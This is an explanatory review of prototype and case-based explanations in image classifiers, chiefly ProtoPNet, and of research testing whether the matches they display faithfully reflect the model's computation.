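# Whether prototype and case-based explanations reflect how a model really reasons

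## How models explain themselves by prototypes and past cases

An explanation by example justifies a decision by pointing to a familiar case that resembles the new one. A radiologist who suspects a tumour may compare the scan with textbook images of tumours, and a lawyer may cite a precedent, an earlier court decision that constrains later ones. Some artificial intelligence (AI) models explain their decisions in the same way. A program that sorts photographs of birds by species can display, beside its answer, a patch of the new photograph and a matching patch from a labelled photograph in its training data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), an overview of the field, describes a program that identifies a clay-colored sparrow and gives as its reasons that the head and the wing bars each resemble a stored example from that species.

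In this literature, a prototype is a stored example, or part of one, that a model compares with each new input to reach a decision. A case is a whole past example, such as an earlier patient or lawsuit, that someone offers to explain or justify a decision. Both appeal because anyone can check a resemblance by looking, without knowing the mathematics. But the model compares lists of numbers while a person compares pictures, so they may not agree on what is similar. The resemblance a person is shown may have had little to do with the model's decision.

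### How ProtoPNet reaches a decision

Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Most later designs follow ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. It is a part-prototype network, which scores each class by how closely regions of the image match learned prototypes. Chen and colleagues trained it on photographs of 200 bird species and, separately, 196 car models.

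The model receives a bird photograph as a square of 224 by 224 pixels. The backbone, a large neural network already trained on a big collection of everyday images, turns the pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 positions. Each position corresponds roughly to one square of the photograph and holds a vector, which here is a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. These vectors lie in a space called the latent space. The rest of the model works only with the vectors.

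ProtoPNet stores ten prototypes per species, so 2,000 for the birds, and every prototype is a single vector of the same length as those in the grid. For each prototype the network computes the squared distance, d², to each of the 49 grid vectors: it subtracts one list from the other, squares the differences and adds them up. It then converts each distance into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

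Here log is the natural logarithm and ε is a small positive constant that keeps the fraction finite when the distance is zero. The score is high when the distance is small and falls towards zero as the distance grows.

Each prototype now has 49 scores, one per position. The heat map that a viewer sees shows all of these scores, enlarged to the size of the photograph, but the network uses only the highest one in its decision. A prototype of a head therefore counts in full wherever the head is in the picture.

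For each species, the last layer multiplies each of the 2,000 remaining scores by a weight and adds up the results. A standard function, the softmax, turns these totals into probabilities. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a prototypical head of that species and 4.392 against a prototypical wing, and both scores contribute to the woodpecker total. In another, the best-matching patch of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a head prototype of its own species and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a similar-looking bird.

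### A worked example

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, with two prototypes each, and let ε be 0.0001. Each distance below is the smallest for that prototype anywhere in the grid. For each class, its own prototypes have a weight of 1 and the other class's prototypes have a weight of −0.5.

| Prototype | Squared distance | Similarity score | Adds to total for A | Adds to total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
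| A, first | 0.1 | 2.40 | 2.40 | −1.20 |
| A, second | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.35 |
| B, first | 0.5 | 1.10 | −0.55 | 1.10 |
| B, second | 2.0 | 0.41 | −0.20 | 0.41 |
| Total | | | 2.34 | −0.04 |

The network answers A with a probability of about 0.92, mostly because of a single close match. The logarithm makes a prototype's score rise most steeply as its distance approaches zero. Halving the distance of B's second prototype from 2.0 to 1.0 would raise its score by only 0.29, whereas a perfect match, at distance zero, would score 9.21.

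All four prototypes in the table count toward the totals, but they do not affect the answer equally. Removing A's first prototype makes the totals about −0.06 for A and 1.16 for B, so the answer changes from A to B. Removing B's second prototype instead keeps the answer at A and widens its lead.

### Where the prototypes come from

Chen and colleagues train the network on photographs labeled only by species. They don't label parts such as heads or wings, or choose the prototypes by hand. The training has three stages, which they may repeat.

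In the first stage, training adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together and keeps the last-layer weights fixed at the values in the table, 1 and −0.5. It penalises the network for wrong answers, for photographs with no patch close to any prototype of their own species, and for photographs with a patch close to a prototype of another species. As a result, patches that help to identify a species gather around that species' prototypes in latent space.

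At the end of this stage, a prototype is a point in latent space that may not correspond to any image. The next stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from any training photograph of the same species, so that every prototype represents a real image patch. Chen and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, if projection moves the prototypes only a short distance, it cannot change the network's answer on a photograph it already classified correctly by a large enough margin.

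The last stage adjusts only the weights. It pushes the −0.5 weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues want the network to rely less on arguments of the form "this is species B because it does not look like species A". If all four negative weights in the worked example fell to zero, the totals would be 3.09 and 1.50, and the probability of A would drop to about 0.83.

To show a prototype to a person, the software runs the source photograph through the network, enlarges the map of scores for that prototype, and cuts out the smallest rectangle containing the top five per cent of values. The rectangle shows where in the source photograph the prototype's vector matches best, but the network uses the vector itself to calculate the sum.

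ProtoPNet was nearly as accurate as the same backbones without a prototype layer. On cropped bird photographs it lost at most 3.5 percentage points, and with two of the six backbones it did slightly better. Three ProtoPNets with their totals added together reached 84.8 per cent accuracy, close to the best networks of the time.

Many variants followed. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, surveyed 53 papers on part-prototype models from 2019 to 2025, 42 of them about images, and found that the models are not yet widely used. One obstacle is training. Moffett, Willard and colleagues, in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, report that these networks are very sensitive to their training settings and hard to follow because they have so many prototypes. To address this, they measure the angle between two vectors instead of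 the distance. The rest of the method, comparing patches with prototypes and adding up the scores, has changed less.

### Three things a displayed example can be

A user who sees two pictures side by side cannot tell from the display how the older picture relates to the decision. At least three relationships are possible, and they support very different conclusions.

The example given as an explanation may be part of the model's computation. ProtoPNet adds up scores for how similar the input is to its prototypes, so changing a prototype changes the sum. Older methods also compute with their examples. Nearest-neighbour classification, for instance, labels a new item by a vote among the stored items closest to it.

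A past case offered as an explanation may be one that influenced training. Each labelled photograph slightly changes the network's internal settings as it learns, and some of these changes affect a particular answer more than others. An influential photograph need not resemble the new one, and the network does not retrieve it when producing an answer. Influence functions are used to find such photographs by estimating how an output would change if one training case had counted for less.

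A case-based explanation may also be an illustration chosen after the prediction. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a method that goes back to work by Caruana and colleagues in 1999. After an ordinary network makes its prediction, a separate search finds the training cases whose internal representations are closest to that of the new case. The user is shown these cases as the reason for the prediction. For example, a tumour is said to be classed as malignant because the model represents it as similar to these other tumours. The neighbours are not arbitrary, since the search uses the network's own representations, and Lipton allows that they may give a doctor useful intuition. But no step of the prediction used them, so the network would have returned the same diagnosis even if the stored cases had been deleted after training.

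One picture can fill more than one of these roles. For example, the photograph behind a ProtoPNet prototype supplies a term in the computation and also helped train the backbone. Evidence that a picture fills one role is not evidence that it fills another, because a case can fairly illustrate a decision it had no effect on.

### Where the idea came from

The word "prototype" came to this field from psychology, where Rosch used it for the members of a category that people judge to be its clearest cases. *Principles of Categorization* summarised a decade of evidence against the older view that a category has a definition and everything that meets it belongs equally. People agree closely on which members are the clearest cases, and they are faster to confirm that those members belong. It also sounds right to say that a penguin is "technically a bird", but not to say the same of a robin.

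Psychologists disagreed about whether people classify things using a stored average or memories of individual examples. In a well-known type of experiment, people learned to sort distorted versions of a pattern, then classified the undistorted original, which they had never seen, almost as quickly and accurately as the items they had studied. Many took this to mean that people store an average. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, argued that memories of individual examples, or exemplars, could produce the same result. In their theory, a new item calls up similar exemplars, and the probability of placing it in a category equals its summed similarity to that category's exemplars divided by its summed similarity to all exemplars. Similarities on separate dimensions multiply, so one large difference can outweigh many resemblances, which is why people don't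 classify a mannequin as a person. Across four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, this theory fitted the data better than its rivals.

ProtoPNet resembles both prototype and exemplar theories. In the first stage of training, a prototype is like an average, a point around which patches of one species cluster. Projection then replaces it with a single exemplar. The way ProtoPNet combines evidence is less like Medin and Schaffer's model, because it adds up the evidence from different parts, so a bird can match a species poorly on the head and still be assigned to it if that species has the highest total score.

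None of this shows that the network classifies as people do. Rosch warned that findings about typicality "do not constitute any particular model of processes". Many different mechanisms could produce the same judgments. She also warned that speaking of the prototype of a natural category is mostly a grammatical convenience. Chen and colleagues claim only that their network's reasoning qualitatively resembles the way ornithologists and physicians explain a classification to others.

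In AI, this approach began with case-based reasoning. In the 1980s Roger Schank, Janet Kolodner and others built programs that handled a new problem by retrieving a similar old one and adapting its solution. Researchers later applied the idea to neural networks. Before ProtoPNet, several of its inventors built a network that compared whole images with prototypes, but it needed a second network to draw each prototype as a picture, and the drawings were not realistic for natural photographs. ProtoPNet solved this problem by using patches of real training images as prototypes.

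The main argument for building such models comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin, who is also a co-author of ProtoPNet, objects to the common practice of training an opaque model and then a second model to explain it. A second model that always agreed with the first could replace it, but if it agrees only 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are wrong and a user cannot tell which. Even when the two models produce the same outputs, they may do so for different reasons. For example, if a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, a second model could match its predictions using race, because race correlates with both in the data. Rudin also criticizes heat maps, citing a network whose map of the evidence that a picture showed a Siberian husky looked essentially the same as its map of the evidence for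 a transverse flute.

Rudin's alternative is a model designed to be interpretable, so that its explanation is its computation. The leading candidate for images was the prototype network. Rudin wrote that its explanations "are the actual computations of the model".

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it reports what produced the model's output, from its plausibility, the degree to which it convinces a person. They wrote about models that process language, but their terms are now used well beyond that field. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right. The danger is a plausible explanation that is unfaithful. Jacovi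 and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive explanation and mistakes that explanation for the model's reasoning.

They say that "interpretable by design" is a claim like any other, and that models described this way should face the same tests as explanations added afterwards. A recent example is attention mechanisms, which give each word in a text a weight as the model processes it. People treated these weights as built-in explanations until several experiments cast doubt on whether they showed what drove the output.

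Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out testing faithfulness by asking people, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. They describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model had used.

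Intervention can provide evidence that an explanation is faithful. If an explanation identifies part of the input as decisive, an experimenter can erase that part and see whether the output changes, or erase the rest and see whether the output stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail such tests in some cases, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They therefore treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary by task and kind of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses these definitions, including the idea that faithfulness comes in degrees.

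Rudin and the critics of prototype explanations disagree less than it seems. Nobody disputes ProtoPNet's final sum, which anyone can recompute from the scores and weights. The critics doubt what people infer from the pictures, because the sum alone can't guarantee that those inferences are correct.

### The claims behind the pictures

Accepting a ProtoPNet explanation means accepting three claims. Two concern faithfulness, and experiments on the network can test them without human judges, while the third depends on human perception.

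The box on the photograph marks the position where a prototype's score peaks. Viewers naturally assume that the score came from the pixels inside the box, but it may also depend on pixels outside it, as Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) point out in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. By the time the network computes a score, the backbone may have mixed information from other parts of the image into the vector at that position. If the box surrounds a wing, for example, part of the score could come from the background.

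A prototype explanation also implies that the prototype shown matters to the output. A display usually shows a few strong matches, but the totals depend on every prototype of every class. In the worked example, removing one prototype reversed the answer, while removing another did not. A real network has many more prototypes, and Elhadri and colleagues note that assigning a fixed number to each class makes many of them redundant. A high-scoring prototype may therefore have near-copies that would produce the same decision if it were removed.

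The remaining claim is that people would see the likeness too. A similarity score is a single number, so it does not show whether two patches match in colour, shape or texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020) shows a green patch from a spotted catbird that ProtoPNet matched closely to a patch of a quite different colour on another species. A person might look for something green. When Nauta and colleagues altered the colours, shapes and textures in turn, they found that the score depended on the dotted pattern and hardly at all on colour.

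The gap can be wider than that. *PIP-Net* (2023) describes a toy task with clip-art scenes in which two children are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. Because training rewards a network for giving all the happy pictures the same prototypes, it could learn a single prototype for both the sun and the dog. The explanation of a happy picture might then be that this dog looks like that sun, which would be correct as a description of their distance in latent space.

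## What the design guarantees and what it leaves open

The case for part-prototype networks rests on the last step of their calculation. In ProtoPNet this step is a weighted sum, which Chen and colleagues compare to a scoring sheet where each class earns points for its matches. The sheet is the explanation, so no second model has to approximate the calculation. Adding the totals of several networks only makes the sheet longer.

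Chen and colleagues contrast this with networks that highlight important parts of a picture but contain no prototypes. Any prototypes a researcher later found for such a network would have played no part in its prediction, just as the neighbours in Lipton's example played none.

*ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) builds prototype networks for heart recordings and makes the same case, describing the explanations as "inherently faithful to the model's decision process" because the user sees the same examples that support the prediction. *This Looks Better than That* (Willard, Mokel and colleagues, 2024) also argues that the design need not reduce accuracy much. With better-tuned settings and an angle-based similarity measure, the original ProtoPNet outperformed earlier part-prototype models on the bird photographs.

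Rudin's position has also stayed much the same. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-wrote, prefers interpretable models wherever they are feasible and defines them as models whose decision logic is "specified explicitly by design and constrained to human-scale complexity". ProtoPNet's last layer, which only multiplies and adds, comes close to this definition. The backbone doesn't, because it has millions of internal settings learned in training, and the scoring sheet doesn't show how it turns pixels into vectors.

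Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023), in *Keep the Faith*, define the boundary more formally, using conditions that earlier researchers proposed for faithful explanations. One condition, completeness, requires the credit given to the inputs to add up to the change in the output. Another requires that an input with no effect gets no credit. A weighted sum meets all of these conditions for the numbers it adds up. Wolf and colleagues object that ProtoPNet's logarithm means the conditions don't hold for the distances, but they still hold for the similarity scores, which are what the user sees. The guarantee therefore applies only from the scores onward.

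### A short list from a long sum

Even for the scores, the guarantee applies to the whole sum, but a display usually shows only a few of its terms. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins to show how much this can matter.

The network has five prototypes. On one photograph they score 1, 3, 1, 8 and 2, and the 8 is for a royal penguin's beak. After weighting, the totals are 115 for royal and 47 for emperor, so the network answers royal. A display of only the best match would explain that answer by the royal beak. On another photograph the scores are 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2. The royal total is still 115, but two emperor prototypes now match well enough to raise the emperor total to 137. The network therefore answers emperor, but the display would still show the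 royal beak because it is still the best match.

Soria and colleagues then calculated how many of the best matches a display must include to guarantee the model's answer. They let each prototype missing from the display take any score between zero and the lowest score shown. If no combination of those scores would change the answer, the display is sufficient. They trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections and averaged the results.

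| Images | Prototypes needed, correct answers | Prototypes needed, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Cars | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Cats and dogs | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Flowers | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Birds | 217.0 | 352.0 |

On average, ten prototypes were enough only for the handwritten digits. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the usual ProtoPNet explanations from these models are misleading.

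That conclusion depends on a strict standard. The calculation allows combinations of scores that perhaps no photograph would produce, so a shorter list might be enough in practice. Soria and colleagues also tried a tighter method that rules out many of these combinations. The distance between two prototypes is fixed, so a vector's distance from one limits its possible distance from the other. This method counts pairings of a prototype with a grid position, and the bird network has 98,000 of them. Correct answers needed 671 pairings on average, while wrong answers needed all of them. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to newer prototype networks.

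A display of ten prototypes shows only some of the scores that the model adds up, so it lacks the exactness of the full sum. A few strong matches can still be informative, and a user may not need certainty.

### What a grid position can depend on

The remaining gaps are in the steps from the photograph to the scores. ProtoPNet uses a convolutional backbone, which computes each value from a small window of the previous layer, often three positions by three. After two such layers, a value's receptive field, the part of the photograph that can affect it, is five by five pixels, and after three layers it is seven by seven. Receptive fields grow much faster when some layers shrink the grid.

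Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, point out that in most backbones that earlier part-prototype papers tested, the average receptive field at the final grid covers the entire photograph. The smallest, in VGG19, covers about 70 per cent. Each of ProtoPNet's 49 vectors can therefore depend on all or most of the pixels, but the display draws a box around only the top 5 per cent of the heat map. Carmichael and colleagues ask whether it is fair to suggest that only this small region contributed. *This actually looks like that* (2024) raises the same objection and describes it as likely to apply to all models derived from ProtoPNet.

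Some later designs use a vision transformer as the backbone. The transformer cuts the photograph into patches and gives each patch a vector. At every layer, an operation called attention updates each patch's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors from all the patches, so a single layer lets any patch affect any other, however far apart they are.

The problem affects both pictures in the comparison. A prototype is a vector from the grid of a training photograph, so it too can contain information from outside the rectangle that represents it. When a display seems to compare two heads, the model may be comparing two whole birds, or two birds and their backgrounds.

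A receptive field shows only which pixels could affect a score. A distant pixel may lie inside it and change the score by almost nothing. Researchers have to take measurements on trained networks to learn how much of a score comes from outside the box, because analyzing the design can't settle it.

### From the grid to the photograph

The software makes the heat map by enlarging and smoothing a grid of scores. Carmichael and colleagues warn that the smoothing leads non-experts to think the network estimated each pixel's importance, when it computed only 49 scores.

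Stretching the grid also assumes that each cell's position matches a position in the photograph, so that the top-left cell describes the top-left corner. The prototype layer doesn't enforce this. Carmichael and colleagues note that swapping the grid's rows and columns would break the match. ProtoPNet uses only each prototype's highest score, wherever it occurs, so it would still give every photograph the same scores and the same answer. Only the heat maps would change, with a match at the top right now appearing at the bottom left, so a correct answer is not evidence that the heat map is in the right place.

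Wolf and colleagues prove the point with a tiny network. Its input is a three-by-three-pixel picture in which only the top-left pixel is nonzero. The first layer moves everything one step down and to the right. The second layer does the same but keeps only every other position, which leaves a two-by-two grid with its only active cell at the bottom right. Enlarging this grid would highlight the bottom-right corner of the picture, although the signal came from the top left. Because Wolf and colleagues chose the weights by hand, the example shows only that the design permits this mismatch. Trained networks may preserve positions much better.

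Wolf and colleagues propose replacing the heat map with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The method treats pixels as the players. It blanks out different combinations of pixels and credits each pixel with the average change in the prototype's distance when that pixel is restored. The credits add up to the total change, as completeness requires. There are far too many combinations to compute them all, so Wolf and colleagues approximate the values after training. Their explanation of how pixels affect scores therefore relies on the kind of approximation that part-prototype networks avoid in their final step.

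### Alike in what respect?

Even if a network had no leakage, so that every score came only from the pixels inside its box, a user would still not know in what respect those pixels matched the prototype. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that saying two things are similar is empty until someone specifies in what respect. The psychologists Medin, Goldstone and Gentner took up the same problem in *Respects for Similarity* (1993).

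Any two things are alike in countless ways. A sparrow and a brick are both lighter than a car, smaller than a house and found in gardens. In conversation, the context usually shows which similarity matters. If someone holds up a paint sample and asks for something similar, the listener knows to match the colour and ignore the size. A court that follows a precedent can explain why the two cases are alike.

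ProtoPNet measures similarity in a definite way, by distance in latent space, but that distance has no name a person would recognise. It also combines many differences into one number. Suppose a patch and a prototype differ by 0.5 on one of their 128 numbers and agree on all the others. The squared distance is 0.25 and the similarity score is about 1.61. A patch that differs from the prototype by 0.1 on 25 of the numbers, and agrees on the rest, has the same distance and score. One patch might differ in colour and the other slightly in shape, texture and background, and a user could not tell from the score which was which.

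Nauta and colleagues tried to determine by experiment which visual properties make part of an image similar to a prototype. They trained a ProtoPNet on bird photographs and made five altered versions of each: one with shifted hues, one with paler colours, one with less contrast, one warped along a wave to distort shapes, and one smoothed to remove texture. They set the strength of the changes so that each kind moved the pictures by the same average distance in latent space.

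The importance of a characteristic is how much the similarity score drops when that characteristic changes. For hue, it is the score of the original photograph minus the score of the hue-shifted version, both taken at the same grid position. To describe a prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues average these drops over all the training photographs, giving more weight to those that match the prototype closely.

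Several prototypes depended on different features from those their images suggested. For one that pictured red, webbed feet, hue mattered far more than shape, though a viewer might take it for a detector of webbed feet. Hue mattered little for another that showed a red eye, and its closest matches from another species were birds with dark and light stripes around the eye. Four prototypes of the white pelican looked much alike, but on one test photograph two of them depended on hue, one on texture, and one on shape and contrast. A single prototype could also match some photographs by shape and others by hue or texture.

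This evidence is useful because it comes from changing the input and observing the score, not from judging what looks reasonable. But Nauta and colleagues chose characteristics that matter to human vision, and a network may rely on patterns outside that list. They acknowledge that the changes overlap, since smoothing away texture can also soften shapes. They also altered the whole photograph, so if the receptive field is large, a change of hue in the background could lower the score. They report no significant difference between importance values from the training and test photographs, but the very small p-values they give would normally indicate one.

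Another option is to design the network to show which visual property, such as colour or shape, a match is based on. Elhadri and colleagues describe a later model, LucidPPN, that makes the role of colour explicit but leaves shape and texture unexplained. Most part-prototype networks still display a match without indicating its basis.

### When tests of faithfulness disagree

Investigating these gaps requires experiments, but their results depend on which test of faithfulness is used. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common criteria can rank the same explanations in different orders.

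The criteria apply to explanations that pick out the important features of an input, such as words or regions:

- Sufficiency keeps only the chosen features and measures how far the model's output falls. A small fall is better.
- Comprehensiveness removes the chosen features and measures the fall. A large fall is better.
- Infidelity applies when an explanation gives each feature a number. It compares the changes these numbers predict with the changes that occur, and a small error is better.

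The proof uses a model with four features and an output of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The numbers given to the features differ across three explanations, so each explanation has a different pair of highest-scoring features.

| Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Fall when only these remain (lower is better) | Fall without these (higher is better) |
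|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each criterion ranks a different explanation first. The explanation in the top row perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. But it ranks last on sufficiency, because features 1 and 2 produce almost no output without the others. It also ranks last on comprehensiveness, because features 3 and 4 produce an output of 6 by themselves.

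This constructed example doesn't show how often the criteria conflict in practice, but Shanklin and colleagues conclude from it that calling a set of features important may mean either of two things: that the answer depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it. Each criterion tests one of these claims, so the choice between them should depend on what the explanation is for. Researchers often don't specify that purpose. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explaining models from three major conferences. By this classification, 56 per cent of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11 per cent formally defined any goal for their explanations.

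Shapley values also reflect a choice about how to divide joint effects, as Shanklin and colleagues show with a loan example. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy borrowing together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a letter giving the two main reasons for refusal would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the borrowing would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either late payments or inquiries would. Shapley values would likewise split the joint effect of two regions of a photograph that raise a prototype's score only in combination.

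Wolf and colleagues compared their Shapley maps with ProtoPNet's heat maps on a measure that removes the highest-ranked pixels first and tracks how the output changes. The Shapley maps did better by a factor of more than 1,000. This is strong evidence about which pixels the score depends on, but it is not evidence that those pixels would be enough to produce the score.

Shanklin and colleagues' proof covers only explanations that select or weight features, and their framework leaves out tests that alter the model itself, so the proof does not directly cover removing prototypes. But the same ambiguity arises there. Soria and colleagues ask whether the displayed prototypes are enough to determine the answer, while deleting a prototype tests whether the answer depends on it. If a bird's head and wing are each enough to identify the species, erasing the head may not change the answer.

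## Experiments that change the image

Researchers can test what a similarity score depends on by changing some pixels, running the network again and comparing the scores. Nauta and colleagues altered colours, shapes and textures in this way to find out what a match was based on. Others later used specially computed noise to show that the explanations could fail, and more recently researchers have tried to measure how much of a score comes from outside the highlighted region.

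### Moving a match without changing the answer

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) start from the premise that for people to understand a ProtoPNet explanation, two patches must be close in latent space if and only if they look alike to a person. They trained three ProtoPNets on the bird photographs, each with a different convolutional backbone, and tried to break this condition in both directions.

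In the first experiment, the researchers took a correctly classified photograph in which the network had matched a head prototype to the bird's head. They then computed noise that would raise the prototype's score at another place, such as the stomach, and lower it at the head. The noise changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to see. After 40 rounds of adjustment, the network still named the right species, but it matched the head prototype to the stomach, with a higher score than the real head had received.

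ProtoPNet's answer can stay the same when a match moves from the head to the stomach, because if the match's score is similar, the total barely changes. Someone who checked only the network's accuracy would therefore miss the problem.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested how often this works on 200 correctly classified photographs. For each one, they took the five best-matching prototypes and counted a success if they could move any of the five to any other place. They succeeded on 99.5 per cent of the photographs with one backbone and 93.0 per cent with another.

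Adversarial training, a known defence, adds noise of this kind to the training images. It was only partly effective, cutting the success rates to 34.0 and 27.0 per cent. It also greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent with the first backbone and from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent with the second.

Crafted noise fools neural networks of every kind, and Hoffmann and colleagues call this result "not overly surprising". It proves that images can be close in latent space without looking alike, but not how often this happens with unaltered photographs.

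### A cue missing from the explanation

The second experiment is closer to everyday use. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and applied heavy JPEG compression to only those species' training photographs. JPEG compression leaves faint traces that people rarely notice. Something similar could happen by accident if a hospital collected scans of sick and healthy patients from different machines.

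The networks learned to use the compression. Their accuracy was 80 to 82 per cent when the test photographs had the same pattern of compression as the training photographs, and 45 to 50 per cent when none were compressed. Only about half of the photographs differ between these two test sets, so accuracy on that half must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points.

The explanations did not reveal this. For a compressed photograph, the display showed a patch of the bird beside a similar patch of a known bird, as it should. When Hoffmann and colleagues ran the uncompressed version of the same photograph, the score for that prototype dropped sharply, although the two versions look the same to a person. The ranking of the prototypes also changed, and the best matches for one version were often not the best for the other.

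This problem also has a partial remedy. They trained new networks on photographs that each had a 50 per cent chance of being compressed, regardless of species. Accuracy was then about 75 per cent on the partly compressed test set and 76 to 78 per cent on the uncompressed one, and the scores varied much less. This works because compression no longer helps to identify the species, but someone has to think of compression beforehand. A user who relied on the explanations to find such a cue would have missed it.

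Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as a "call for caution" and say they don't dispute the general usefulness of prototype explanations. Their main worry is medical imaging. Anyone can see that a stomach is not a head, but few people could spot a similar mistake in a scan, especially if they were using the network to learn something new about a disease.

### Changing only the pixels outside the box

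Sacha and colleagues designed a benchmark to test whether a score comes from inside the box on the display, which neither earlier experiment tests. For each bird photograph in the test set, they find the prototype with the highest score and draw a box around the top 10 per cent of its heat map. They then compute noise that lowers the score as far as possible, and add it only outside the box. If the score depended only on the pixels in the box, it would not change.

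The benchmark covers ProtoPNet and three models derived from it. TesNet replaces ProtoPNet's distance with a different measure of similarity, ProtoPool lets several species share a prototype, and ProtoTree uses prototypes as the branching points of a decision tree. In the table below, the shift of the box is 0 per cent if the new box coincides with the old one and 100 per cent if they don't overlap. All figures are averages over three training runs.

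| Network | Shift of the box (%) | Fall in the score (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 76.4 | 68.2 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 80.8 | 76.0 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 82.5 | 70.4 |

Changes outside the box lowered ProtoPNet's score by almost a quarter, and an average of 13.5 more prototypes from other species overtook the original best match. Sacha and colleagues attribute TesNet's smaller drop mainly to its similarity measure, because removing the special terms from its training made little difference.

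The size of the drop also depends on the backbone. With VGG16, ProtoPNet's score fell by only 7.0 per cent. Sacha and colleagues think this is probably because each position in VGG16's final grid depends on a smaller area of the photograph. If so, the receptive field affects how much outside pixels can influence a trained network, as the analysis of the design suggests.

They also propose a way to reduce the problem. During training, the network processes each photograph twice, the second time with everything outside the best-matching region blanked out, and is penalised if the two heat maps differ. They combine this with blanking out or adding noise to random rectangles in the training photographs. With both changes, ProtoPNet's score fell by only 1.7 per cent in the benchmark, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at about 76 per cent. The second pass made training about 40 per cent slower.

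These figures describe a worst case, because the noise is designed to lower one particular score. A fall of 23.7 per cent does not mean that 23.7 per cent of the score on an untouched photograph came from outside the box. A small fall also does not prove that the score depends only on what is inside the box, since faint noise could have little effect on a score that still depends on something large outside it, such as a stretch of water behind a duck.

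*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) adapts the benchmark by adding mild random noise outside the box. This noise is more like what a camera produces, but it leaves the surroundings recognisable, so a score that stays steady could still depend on them.

### Drawing the box in the right place

Some of the mismatch may come from how the box is drawn, which ProtoPNet and ProtoTree both base on an enlarged grid of scores. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, compared this method with others that trace a score back through the network to the pixels. Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) was the best of these in most of their tests. It divides the score among the values in each layer in turn until it reaches the photograph.

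The test blackens the pixels that a map ranks highest, in steps up to 2 per cent of the photograph, and records how much of the similarity score remains. If the map is right, little should remain. The table shows the average remaining score across all steps for patches of test photographs, with a ResNet-50 backbone. A map of random values serves as a baseline.

| Network and images | Score left, enlarged grid (%) | Score left, PRP (%) | Score left, random map (%) |
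|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 71 | 61 | 93 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 88 | 68 | 94 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 95 | 65 | 98 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 91 | 71 | 97 |

ProtoTree's own maps were barely better than random ones. ProtoPNet's maps did better on birds, probably because Xu-Darme and colleagues cropped those photographs around the bird, which makes a map less likely to miss the bird entirely.

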